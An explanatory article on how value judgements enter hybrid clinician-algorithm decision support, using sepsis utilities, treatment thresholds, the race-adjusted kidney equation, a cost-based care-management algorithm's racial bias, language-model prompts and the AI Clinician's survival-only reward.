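# Human and machine values in hybrid clinical decision-support systems

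## What a hybrid clinical decision is, and where values come into it

In a hybrid clinical decision-support system, a clinician and an algorithm both contribute to a decision about a patient's care. The algorithm may only warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly, or it may recommend a whole treatment plan. Any advice about what to do depends on facts, such as how likely the patient is to survive. It also depends on value judgements about which outcomes count, how much harm a benefit is worth, and whose preferences take priority when people disagree.

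Sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, illustrates this. Doctors in intensive care treat it with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They often have to decide within hours, and the patient is often too ill to say what she would want. Some patients die, and some survive with a lasting disability. Software that recommends a treatment for sepsis therefore weighs death against disability in some way, whether or not its developers thought about the weights.

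### From simple rules to language models

Traditional clinical decision support software matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised store of medical knowledge and shows the clinician an assessment or a recommendation, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). The clinician then decides. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. *Clinical decision support system RHINA*, a paper on a later system for sinus disease, describes one of the early ones, Mycin, which covered the diagnosis and treatment of bacterial infections in hospital patients.

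The simplest systems follow IF-THEN rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives an example. When a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, the software checks the patient's potassium and magnesium results and issues a warning if either is low. Experts write these rules by hand, and a doctor can read them. Developers of machine-learning systems instead fit a statistical model to data, usually the records of past patients. Sutton and colleagues count the difficulty of following such a model's logic among its main problems.

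A risk model gives a probability. Another of the FDA's examples estimates a patient's chance of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. Someone had to choose death as the outcome to predict, but the doctor and patient still have to decide what to do about the estimate. A treatment recommender goes further and names or ranks the options. IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. Software needs some measure of "better" to rank one option above another, so a ranking contains a value judgement that a survival estimate can leave to the doctor and patient.

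Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, take a question or a patient's notes in ordinary language and write advice. They can do all of these jobs, which makes it harder to tell which measure of "better" a given answer is based on. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites an American Medical Association figure that 81% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, though this includes tools that write notes or schedule appointments. Regulated use for advice on individual patients is much rarer. In the European Union, only one language-model system of that kind, Prof. Valmed, had medical device status in January 2026, according to *Blocking the Reflection*.

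*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that enrolled 9,691 patients. The 103 clinical officers, in 16 facilities, worked with or without a language model in the electronic record. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, with no significant difference after adjustment. The trialists judged the assistance safe and any benefit probably modest. There was little room for improvement because treatment failed so rarely in both groups, and we can infer little from the result about intensive care, where many more patients do badly.

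These systems are hybrid because the human is part of the system. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "system" to mean the clinician and the machine together and treats each as a component. Values matter on both sides because the patient's treatment depends on the clinician as well as the machine. For example, a machine that gives weight to disability will change nothing if doctors ignore its advice. If the machine counts only deaths, it may still do little harm when the doctor using it asks the family what the patient would accept.

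*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) breaks the joint decision into modelling, exchanging and resolving. In a sepsis case, the machine might estimate survival under each treatment (modelling). The doctor reads the estimate and adds that the patient refused a long stay on a ventilator last year (exchanging), then somebody settles on a treatment (resolving). Wilson and colleagues argue that exchanging and resolving need the most work. They avoid calling the machine a "teammate" or similar, because such words credit an algorithm with intentions and accountability that only people have. The order of steps varies. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study in Germany, trainee general practitioners typically formed their own view of the diagnosis and then used a language model as a second opinion. In other arrangements, the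 machine goes first or passes hard cases to the doctor.

In the United States, the FDA leaves some decision-support software outside its definition of a medical device, provided among other things that the software does not "replace or direct" the clinician's judgement and that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. In the agency's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the review condition because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. Urgent sepsis treatment is one such decision. Software of this kind can still reach the market as a regulated device. The agency's reasoning applies to values as much as to facts, because a doctor with minutes to act has little chance to ask what goal the recommendation was meant to serve.

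### Probability and utility

Decision analysts have a standard way of separating facts from values, which *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces to work of the 1950s. They express the facts as the probability of each outcome and the values as its utility, a number for how good the outcome is to a particular person, here from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). For each available treatment, the analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, and adds the products to get the treatment's expected utility. The treatment with the highest expected utility is the best choice for the person whose utilities were used.

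Here is an example with invented numbers. A patient has sepsis and two treatments are on offer. Under the intensive treatment 62% of patients survive, half of them with severe disability. Under the gentler treatment 58% survive, a fifth of them with severe disability. Call the utility of surviving with severe disability *u*. Then:

- Intensive: 0.31 × 1 + 0.31 × *u* + 0.38 × 0 = 0.31 + 0.31*u*
- Gentler: 0.464 × 1 + 0.116 × *u* + 0.42 × 0 = 0.464 + 0.116*u*

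The two sums are equal when 0.194*u* = 0.154, or when *u* is about 0.79. The intensive treatment is better for this patient if *u* is above that value, and the gentler one is better if *u* is below it.

| Utility of survival with disability (*u*) | Intensive | Gentler | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.464 | Gentler |
| 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.522 | Gentler |
| 0.7 | 0.527 | 0.545 | Gentler |
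| 0.9 | 0.589 | 0.568 | Intensive |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.580 | Intensive |

If a thousand patients all have the intensive treatment, 40 more survive than if they all have the gentler one, but 154 fewer end up in full health and 194 more live with severe disability. Whether the intensive treatment is better depends on how much a life with that disability is worth to the person living it, which data about sepsis cannot determine.

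Suppose a machine and a doctor both use the percentages above. The machine's developers built it to maximise survival, which amounts to setting *u* at 1, so it recommends the intensive treatment for every patient. The doctor knows that her patient would put *u* at 0.5, so she prefers the gentler treatment. Their recommendations differ because they use different values of *u*, so a model that predicted the probabilities more accurately would not resolve the disagreement.

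Facts still matter. For a patient with *u* at 0.6 the gentler treatment is better, but if survival under the intensive treatment were 67% rather than 62%, with half the survivors still disabled, the two would be about level. Sometimes values hardly matter. If only a fifth of the survivors of the intensive treatment were disabled, it would be better at every value of *u*, and people with very different values could all choose it. Yu and colleagues give a real-life example of an eight-year-old boy who is very short for his age and whose body makes almost no growth hormone because of a mutation. They regard treating him with the hormone as uncontroversial.

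The example is crude because it includes only one grade of disability, leaves out what the weeks of treatment are like, and assumes *u* has already been measured, for instance by asking the patient how much risk of death she would accept to avoid the disability. A richer model would have more outcomes, and each would need a utility based on somebody's values.

### Whose values count, and what medical ethics asks for

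Yu and colleagues compare the eight-year-old with a harder case, a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than most of his classmates but has no known medical cause. The boy may feel that even a possible two extra centimetres are worth two years of daily injections. His doctor may weigh rare side effects against a gain that could be zero. His parents, the insurer and the drug's manufacturer each have their own view, and any of them could instruct a language model to argue for it. Without such instructions, the model still gives a default recommendation, which is what a system advises when nobody has told it the patient's preferences.

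In intensive care the parties are much the same, but the patient is often unconscious. Relatives then speak for her, and they may report what she would have wanted or what they can bear. The clinician brings professional norms and memories of earlier patients. The hospital has a limited number of beds, and the payer (an insurer or a public health service) has a budget. Decision support already serves the interests of hospitals and payers. Sutton and colleagues describe a children's heart intensive care unit where a rule limited routine blood panels to one every 24 hours, for a projected saving of $717,538 a year and no increase in deaths or length of stay. That rule does not seem to have harmed the children. A rule that shortened stays for disabled survivors could harm them, though the software might look identical. Developers have preferences too. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians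 Make Sense of AI*, an interview study, AI experts tended to put performance metrics first, while clinicians wanted something they could act on and did not already know.

Medical ethics commonly sorts out these claims using four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Autonomy means respecting a person's informed choices, beneficence means acting for the patient's good, nonmaleficence means not doing harm, and justice means distributing benefits, burdens and resources fairly. In the sepsis example, beneficence seems to favour the treatment with 40 extra survivors, while nonmaleficence draws attention to the people who would have recovered fully under the gentler treatment and now will not. Respecting autonomy means considering what this patient thinks of that trade-off, and justice means also considering whoever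 needs the bed next. The principles have no fixed weights, so a developer cannot simply program them in. Somebody has to decide how much each counts when they conflict, as they do here.

Shared decision-making is the usual way to bring a single patient's values into a clinical decision. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* defines it as a process in which the patient and a health professional first acknowledge that there is a choice to make, then weigh the sensible options, discuss the important consequences, and settle on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* describes guides that follow a similar order: check that the patient understands the illness, explore her values and goals, go through the options, and choose the one that best respects those values.

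Machine advice can upset that order. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, used Watson for Oncology to argue that fixed and hidden value judgements in such a system risk a return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role. Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, which not every cancer patient puts first. Doctor and patient can discuss the ranking and choose something else, but McDougall holds that the patient's values should produce the ranking, not just inform the response to it. That seems right as an ideal. How much it matters in practice depends on how strongly a ranked list influences people who are free to ignore it, which is a question for experiments.

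Telling the doctor what the machine aims at solves only part of the problem. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a patient, Alice, who would put up with the discomfort of chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her values. An algorithm built to maximise years of life might still recommend palliative care, because it estimates that chemotherapy would not give her enough time. Bob may know what the algorithm maximises, see that this sounds like what Alice wants, and still not know whether to follow the recommendation. He also needs to know the reasons for it.

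Evidence on whether AI helps shared decision-making is limited. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* summarises a systematic review that found 39 publications up to March 2024, which were too varied for the reviewers to pool their results. In another review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors and bias. Patients can find a tool useful without getting the treatment they would have chosen on reflection.

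### Three standards for reflecting human values

People who say that a medical AI system should "reflect human values" can mean at least three things: that it should choose as clinicians do, that it should follow the informed preferences of the affected patient, or that its values should come from a fair and public procedure.

Agreement with clinicians is the easiest standard to test, and researchers use it often. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of ChatGPT and Gemini with the decisions of physicians in one intensive care unit. The best reason for this standard is that experienced clinicians know things that never reach the record. They have seen the patient's face and met the family, they answer for the result, and their choices reflect a working balance of benefit and harm that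 nobody has managed to write down. But those choices also reflect the clinicians' mistakes and habits. Agreement also means less once clinicians have seen the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that physicians reviewing 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics judged recommendations actively harmful in 115 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes, so clinician and machine agreed on harmful advice.

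The case for the patient's informed preferences is simpler, because she will live with the outcome or die from it. People in the same clinical state differ in which losses they can tolerate. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a treatment that might make the fingers or limbs swell will look different to a pianist, a professional runner and a teacher. Doctors cannot learn these differences from a chart. But a patient's preferences may not be informed. A patient with sepsis may be delirious, may never have thought about disability, or may answer differently depending on how the doctor phrases the question.

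A public procedure is most justified when one person's treatment uses what another person needs, or when a system must have some default because nobody knows what the patient wants. People affected by the weights can then see them and object. The closest example in Yu and colleagues is the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it according to whether the patient was Black. Major hospitals began to challenge this in 2020, partly because it could delay eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy and equity. Nobody elected the task force, so one can dispute how public the procedure was, but it revealed a trade-off built into the earlier formula. No procedure can guarantee a result that suits each individual, and Yu and colleagues note that a group's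 combined preference need not match any given member's.

The three standards can give different answers about one patient. In the invented sepsis example, with the same numbers, suppose the patient told her husband last year, after long thought, that she would accept severe disability to stay alive, which puts her *u* at 0.9. The unit's doctors have watched many disabled survivors struggle, and in cases like hers they nearly always choose the gentler treatment. A public panel has surveyed local people, settled on a *u* of 0.7 and published the gentler treatment as the default. Software that imitates the doctors or applies the panel's figure recommends the gentler treatment, but her own preferences favour the intensive one.

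If her treatment affects only her, it is hard to see why the doctors' habits or her neighbours' average preference should outweigh what she said, and a sensible panel would let her known preference override its default. But suppose the intensive treatment would take the unit's last bed for ten days, and a second patient stands to gain more from it. Her preference no longer settles the matter, because the second patient has preferences too. A published rule about beds would at least give both families a reason they could examine. Software that imitates the unit's doctors would keep recommending what they had usually done.

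## How value judgements enter prediction targets, thresholds and prompts

In the sepsis example, a single number, *u*, determined how much disability counted, and anyone could see and dispute it. Developers of real systems rarely write down such a number. They choose which records to learn from, what to predict, which inputs to use, how to score the predictions, when to raise an alert and how to show it. Each of these choices can favour some outcomes or patients over others, even when the software makes no recommendation. Yu and colleagues show this with the kidney-function equation, which has only four inputs.

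### The kidney-function equation

The rate at which the kidneys filter blood falls as kidney disease advances. Measuring this rate directly is laborious, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. They use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) to stage kidney disease, set drug doses, and decide who can receive or donate a kidney. Researchers built the eGFR equation by measuring the true rate in groups of participants and fitting a formula that predicts it from creatinine, age, sex and race (Black or non-Black).

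The value judgements begin with the data. The original studies mostly involved Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well the formula would work for many other groups. The researchers then chose closeness to the measured rate as their target, which meant deciding how to measure closeness and how much error to accept. This target is reasonable, but patients care about the rate mainly because it affects outcomes such as whether they get a place on a transplant list.

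Race became an input because it brought the estimates closer to the measured rate. It also raised the estimates for Black patients, which implied, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital lists patients for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, and that the race term raises an estimate by 16%. A White patient with an eGFR of 18 would be listed, but a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine, would have an eGFR of 20.9 and would not be listed until their kidney function declined further.

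The dispute over the race term was about values as well as facts. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, and a race term encourages doctors to treat a social category as a biological one. But if the estimate is too low, a doctor may cut the dose of a drug the patient needs or turn away a willing kidney donor. Two people could agree on the size of every error the equation makes and still disagree about which errors are worse. The task force that recommended the equation without race had to take a position on that. Other specialties have faced the same choice. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 a workshop panel of the American Thoracic Society came out against using race, because doctors were disproportionately missing lung disease in Black patients.

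Leaving race out of a model does not make its other inputs neutral. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are not relevant to strokes but indicate that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

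### Cost as a proxy for need

The choice of prediction target can matter more than any input. American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, and many systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

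The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and compared each patient's score with their later medical costs and with how ill they were.

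The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost but not when judged on health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

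The two results are consistent because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to lower trust in the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill these patients are. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients on the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

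To isolate the effect of the target, they then trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
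|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the third, though each model did reasonably well at finding the patients the other two were built to find. A buyer who compared the models on predictive performance might therefore see little reason to prefer one.

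The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, cost data are easy to get, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mostly work by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a payer who cared only about money might have done better to predict avoidable cost.

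Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, so they could correct the score, but they corrected it only a little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of the score. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Some of that shortfall may reflect eligibility rules rather than the doctors' judgement, but the doctors' involvement clearly did not make up for the flawed target.

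The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost target with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the difference fell by 84%, to 7,758. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, New York regulators wrote to the manufacturer, objecting that relying on past spending favoured White patients, who had had better access to care.

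American law now covers such tools directly, though it focuses more on inputs than on targets. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids covered health providers to discriminate through decision-support tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and certain other traits. The cost algorithm had no race inputs for a search to find, though the general ban could still apply to it. HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the wider rule's protections against racial discrimination after a court struck out the provisions on gender identity.

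*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that ordinary validation would not have caught the problem either, because standard checks would have passed cost as a reliable and well-measured variable. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, therefore ask developers to write down the ideal target (what the decision-maker needs to know) next to the variable the model actually predicts. They contrast the cost algorithm with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Oximeters are designed to measure the right quantity but perform poorly in Black patients, probably because manufacturers calibrated them mainly on White people. Better data could fix an oximeter, but more data on Black patients' spending would only improve the cost algorithm's predictions of the wrong quantity.

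The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the count still misses some people with poor access to care. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients will gain most from extra help, but some may be too ill for it to make much difference, while it might keep a moderately ill patient out of hospital. By choosing a target, a developer decides whether the places should go to those who are worst off or to those who would gain most, which is a question about justice.

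Developers of sepsis alerts face similar choices. They could train an alert on billing codes for sepsis, but coding varies with the doctor and the hospital's billing practice. They could train it on doctors' decisions to start antibiotics, but then every patient whose sepsis the doctors missed would count as healthy. Or they could use organ failure within a day, but then patients whom early treatment saved would appear never to have been in danger. Systems that recommend a course of treatment use a reward instead of a prediction target, and choosing the reward raises the same difficulty.

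### Which mistakes a measure of accuracy counts

Once developers have a target, they need a way to score the predictions. A hypothetical sepsis alert runs on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. It flags 80 of those 100, along with 200 patients who do not have sepsis, so it is right about 780 patients, or 78%. Software that never raised an alert would be useless, but it would be right about 900 patients, or 90%. It would score higher because accuracy counts a missed case of sepsis and a false alarm as equally bad, and few doctors would agree with that.

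How much harm each mistake does depends on what happens next. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues compares the care-management programme with triage in an emergency department, where staff decide who needs a rapid first assessment. An unnecessary assessment does little harm, because the team can look at the patient and move on, while a critically ill patient left in the waiting room may die. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore gave most weight to how many critical cases a triage tool misses. In the care-management programme, a place given to someone who does not need it is unavailable to someone else, so they gave most weight to whether patients with the same score had the same level of need.

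For the triage project, the team asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. The team turned the list into diagnoses and test results available in the records, and discovered that the existing triage tool caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. The list was a value judgement, but people with relevant experience made it openly, and others could dispute it.

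### The treatment threshold

A probability becomes a decision when somebody says how high it has to be before the doctor acts. Decision analysis gives a formula for this. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis. Let *B* be the benefit of giving antibiotics to someone who has it and *H* the harm of giving them to someone who does not, both on the same scale and both compared with not treating. Treatment then has a probability *p* of gaining *B* and a probability 1 − *p* of losing *H*. It is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

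*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The treatment threshold, *p\**, is the probability at which the two sides are equal. Setting *pB* = *H* − *pH* and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*H* + *B*) = *H*, so:

*p\** = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Suppose one doctor thinks mainly of how quickly untreated sepsis kills and puts *B*:*H* at 9:1, so her threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. A colleague gives more weight to the antibiotics' side effects and to resistant bacteria that could harm later patients. He puts the ratio at 7:3, so his threshold is 3/10, or 0.30.

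If a patient has a 15% risk of sepsis, the expected value of treatment on the first doctor's weights is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5, so she treats. On her colleague's weights it is 0.15 × 7 − 0.85 × 3 = −1.5, so he does not. They would agree only if the risk were below 10% or above 30%.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the ratio of benefit to harm that a fixed alert cut-off implies, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. An alert that fires at a predicted risk of 5% implies that the benefit of treating someone who has the condition is 19 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. A developer who leaves the cut-off at the software's default of 50% has assumed that benefit and harm are equal.

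The derivation rests on the simplifying assumptions that every patient with sepsis gains the same amount from treatment and that the only options are to treat now or not at all. In practice, a doctor can often wait an hour and repeat a blood test. A patient may also have a severe drug allergy, which makes *H* much larger than usual. A single cut-off for a whole hospital does not account for such differences, so doctors should be able to depart from it.

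### Net benefit and decision curves

The same weights can score a whole alert system. Each true positive (a flagged patient who has sepsis) gains *B*, and each false positive (a flagged patient who does not) loses *H*. Dividing everything by *B* puts the score in units of true positives. A false positive then costs *H*/*B*, which equals *p\**/(1 − *p\**). With *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives among *n* patients:

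Net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *p\**/(1 − *p\**)

For the invented alert, with 80 true and 200 false positives per 1,000 patients, the first doctor's threshold of 0.10 gives a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.058. This is as good as finding 58 cases per 1,000 with no false alarms. Her colleague's threshold of 0.30 gives 0.08 − 0.2 × 3/7, or about −0.006. By his values, the hospital would do slightly better to switch the alert off if the alternative is to treat nobody.

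A hospital could also treat everyone. The next table compares the three policies, still assuming that 100 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis.

| Threshold *p\** | Follow the alert | Treat everyone | Treat nobody | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0 | Treat everyone |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0 | Follow the alert |
| 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0 | Follow the alert |
| 0.20 | 0.030 | −0.125 | 0 | Follow the alert |
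| 0.30 | −0.006 | −0.286 | 0 | Treat nobody |

The alert is the best of the three for anyone whose threshold lies between about 3% and 29%. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit in this way over a range of thresholds. Yu and colleagues describe it as a way to evaluate models without first measuring anyone's utilities.

The alert in the table has a fixed cut-off, so only the weight on its false positives changes from row to row. When a model reports a probability, the analyst normally moves the cut-off along with *p\**. Suppose the alert comes from such a model, and raising its cut-off from 10% to 30% leaves 60 true and 70 false positives. The net benefit at a threshold of 0.30 is then 0.06 − 0.07 × 3/7, or 0.03, so the second doctor can use the model after all if he can set the cut-off himself.

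A decision curve is most useful when one model is better at every threshold a reasonable person might hold, because people with different values can then agree on that model. When two curves cross, someone has to choose a threshold, and the curves don't show which one to choose or who should choose it. An analyst who plots only thresholds from 5% to 20% has already decided whose values are reasonable, and readers may not notice.

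Net benefit also does not test whether the target is appropriate. If "true positive" means a patient whose care later cost a lot, the cost algorithm could score well. And because the formula counts all patients together, it gives the same result whether the 20 missed cases are spread across the population or all come from one group.

### What the doctor sees

Somebody still has to decide what appears on the screen. A system could show "15% risk of sepsis", "85% chance of no sepsis" or a red banner. The first two state the same fact, but decision analysts found long ago that people's preferences can change with how a doctor or a screen presents the information. A banner is quick to read, but it hides the threshold. If it fires at 10%, it looks the same for a patient at 11% as for one at 80%, so a doctor whose own threshold is 30% cannot tell which alerts she would agree with. A number lets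 her apply her own values, but she has to spend a few seconds thinking about each patient.

Defaults also matter. In the care-management programme, patients above the 97th percentile entered the process automatically, and those between the 55th and the 97th depended on a doctor's response to a prompt. Doctors received no prompt about patients below the 55th, so a sick patient with a low score depended on a doctor thinking of the programme unprompted. By setting these defaults, the hospital effectively decided how much effort it would take to include each patient.

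### Training data, human ratings and prompts

The same kinds of choices are harder to find in a large language model. The developer trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and has to decide what that text includes. OpenAI, for instance, removed erotic material from GPT-4's training data. Medical text also carries values. If most of it comes from American sources, the training data will contain American treatment thresholds more often than those of other countries. Values also change after a text is written. Guidelines from before 2021 recommend the race-adjusted kidney equation, and a model trained on them may repeat that advice unless its developers correct for this.

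In the next stage, fine-tuning, people show the model what a good answer looks like. Contractors write example answers for it to imitate. Others rank several of its answers to the same question, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model, which makes the raters' preferences part of the objective.

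Very few people may supply the judgements used to train a language model. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, OpenAI used about 40 contractors from crowdsourcing websites, selected with a test meant to find people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training on a small team's judgements therefore affected the raters' approval more than a hundredfold difference in size. But approval doesn't reliably indicate good medical advice. A rater may never have seen a patient with sepsis, and may prefer a confident, reassuring answer about antibiotics to one that explains how uncertain the diagnosis is.

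The prompt adds values after training. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with the case of a 14-year-old boy whose family was considering growth hormone. His height had always been around the 10th percentile, and his growth hormone peaked at 8 on a stimulation test. American doctors generally count a result above 10 as normal, while many other countries use 7, so whether the boy has a deficiency depends partly on where he lives. Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy comes from how each party weighs the burdens of treatment against the possible gain in height as from the cut-off.

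They gave GPT-4 the same description of the boy three times and told it to respond as his treating physician, as the insurance company and as his parents. The exercise illustrates how strongly a user can steer a model's advice without changing the patient's details. This early demonstration used one case and one model, so it cannot show how often a role changes the recommendation, which researchers have since measured on newer models. It also leaves the mechanism unclear. A model told to speak for an insurer might put a lower value on two centimetres of height, or it might leave out the evidence that favours treatment. Leaving out evidence would be worse because the reader may not notice the omission and so could not dispute it as they could a stated value.

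In a hospital, the vendor or the IT department would probably write the language model's standing instructions, and the doctor might never see them. An instruction to "avoid unnecessary antibiotics" raises the treatment threshold for sepsis, and "do not miss sepsis" lowers it. Neither specifies the amount, so the doctor cannot compare the resulting threshold with her own, as she could with an alert set at 10%. The Society of General Internal Medicine's *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* warns that tools for clinical advice and for approving insurance payments could give conflicting recommendations about the same patient. Both tools could run on the same language model with different instructions. A doctor contesting an insurer's refusal to pay would then need to see the insurer's prompt, because the medical facts alone might not explain the decision.

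## Writing treatment goals as a reward: the sepsis example

Developers who use reinforcement learning have to express a vague goal, such as "do not miss sepsis", as a number. The software learns to make a series of decisions from a score, called the reward, for what happens afterwards. It searches for the decisions that bring the highest total reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the recommendation.

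The best-known example in intensive care is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained it to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Both help keep blood flowing to the organs, but too much of either can do harm, and doctors vary widely in how much they give.

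### How the AI Clinician works

The researchers took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, blood test results and the drugs given. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar steps, called states. Two more states stood for discharge and death.

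At each step, the software chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible treatments. The lowest level of each is zero, and the highest level of fluid is more than 530 ml in four hours.

The researchers then counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each treatment. If 100 patients in one state received the same treatment and 30 were in a particular healthier state four hours later, the estimated probability of that move would be 30%. They ignored moves that appeared fewer than five times, which restricted the software to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

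The reward was +100 at the end of the record if the patient was still alive 90 days after admission, and −100 if not. There was no reward at any earlier step. To choose a treatment in the middle of a patient's stay, the software therefore needs an estimate of where each option is likely to lead. This is the value function:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = sum over all next states *s′* of *T*(*s′*, *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s′*) + *γV*(*s′*)]

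*Q* is the value of giving treatment *a* in state *s*, *T* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, *R* is any reward received on reaching *s′*, and *V* is the value of being in *s′*. The discount factor *γ*, which was 0.99, reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one treatment gives an 80% chance of reaching a state with a value of 60 and a 20% chance of reaching one with a value of −20. The treatment's value is 0.99 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 20), or 43.6. If another treatment gives an even chance of reaching a state with a value of 80 or one with a value of 0, its value is 39.6, so the software ranks the first treatment higher.

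A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to every state. The software starts with a random policy, works out the value of each state under it, and switches to the highest-value treatment in each state. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. The final policy recommended less fluid than doctors had given and recommended vasopressors more often. In a second set of records, from 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals, doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time.

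### What a reward of plus or minus 100 counts

In the two-treatment example, the AI Clinician's reward subtracts deaths per 100 patients from survivors, which gives the intensive treatment 62 − 38 = 24 and the gentler one 58 − 42 = 16. The reward is the same 100 points whether a patient survives with severe disability or recovers fully. This amounts to setting *u*, the utility of surviving with disability, at 1, so the intensive treatment always scores higher.

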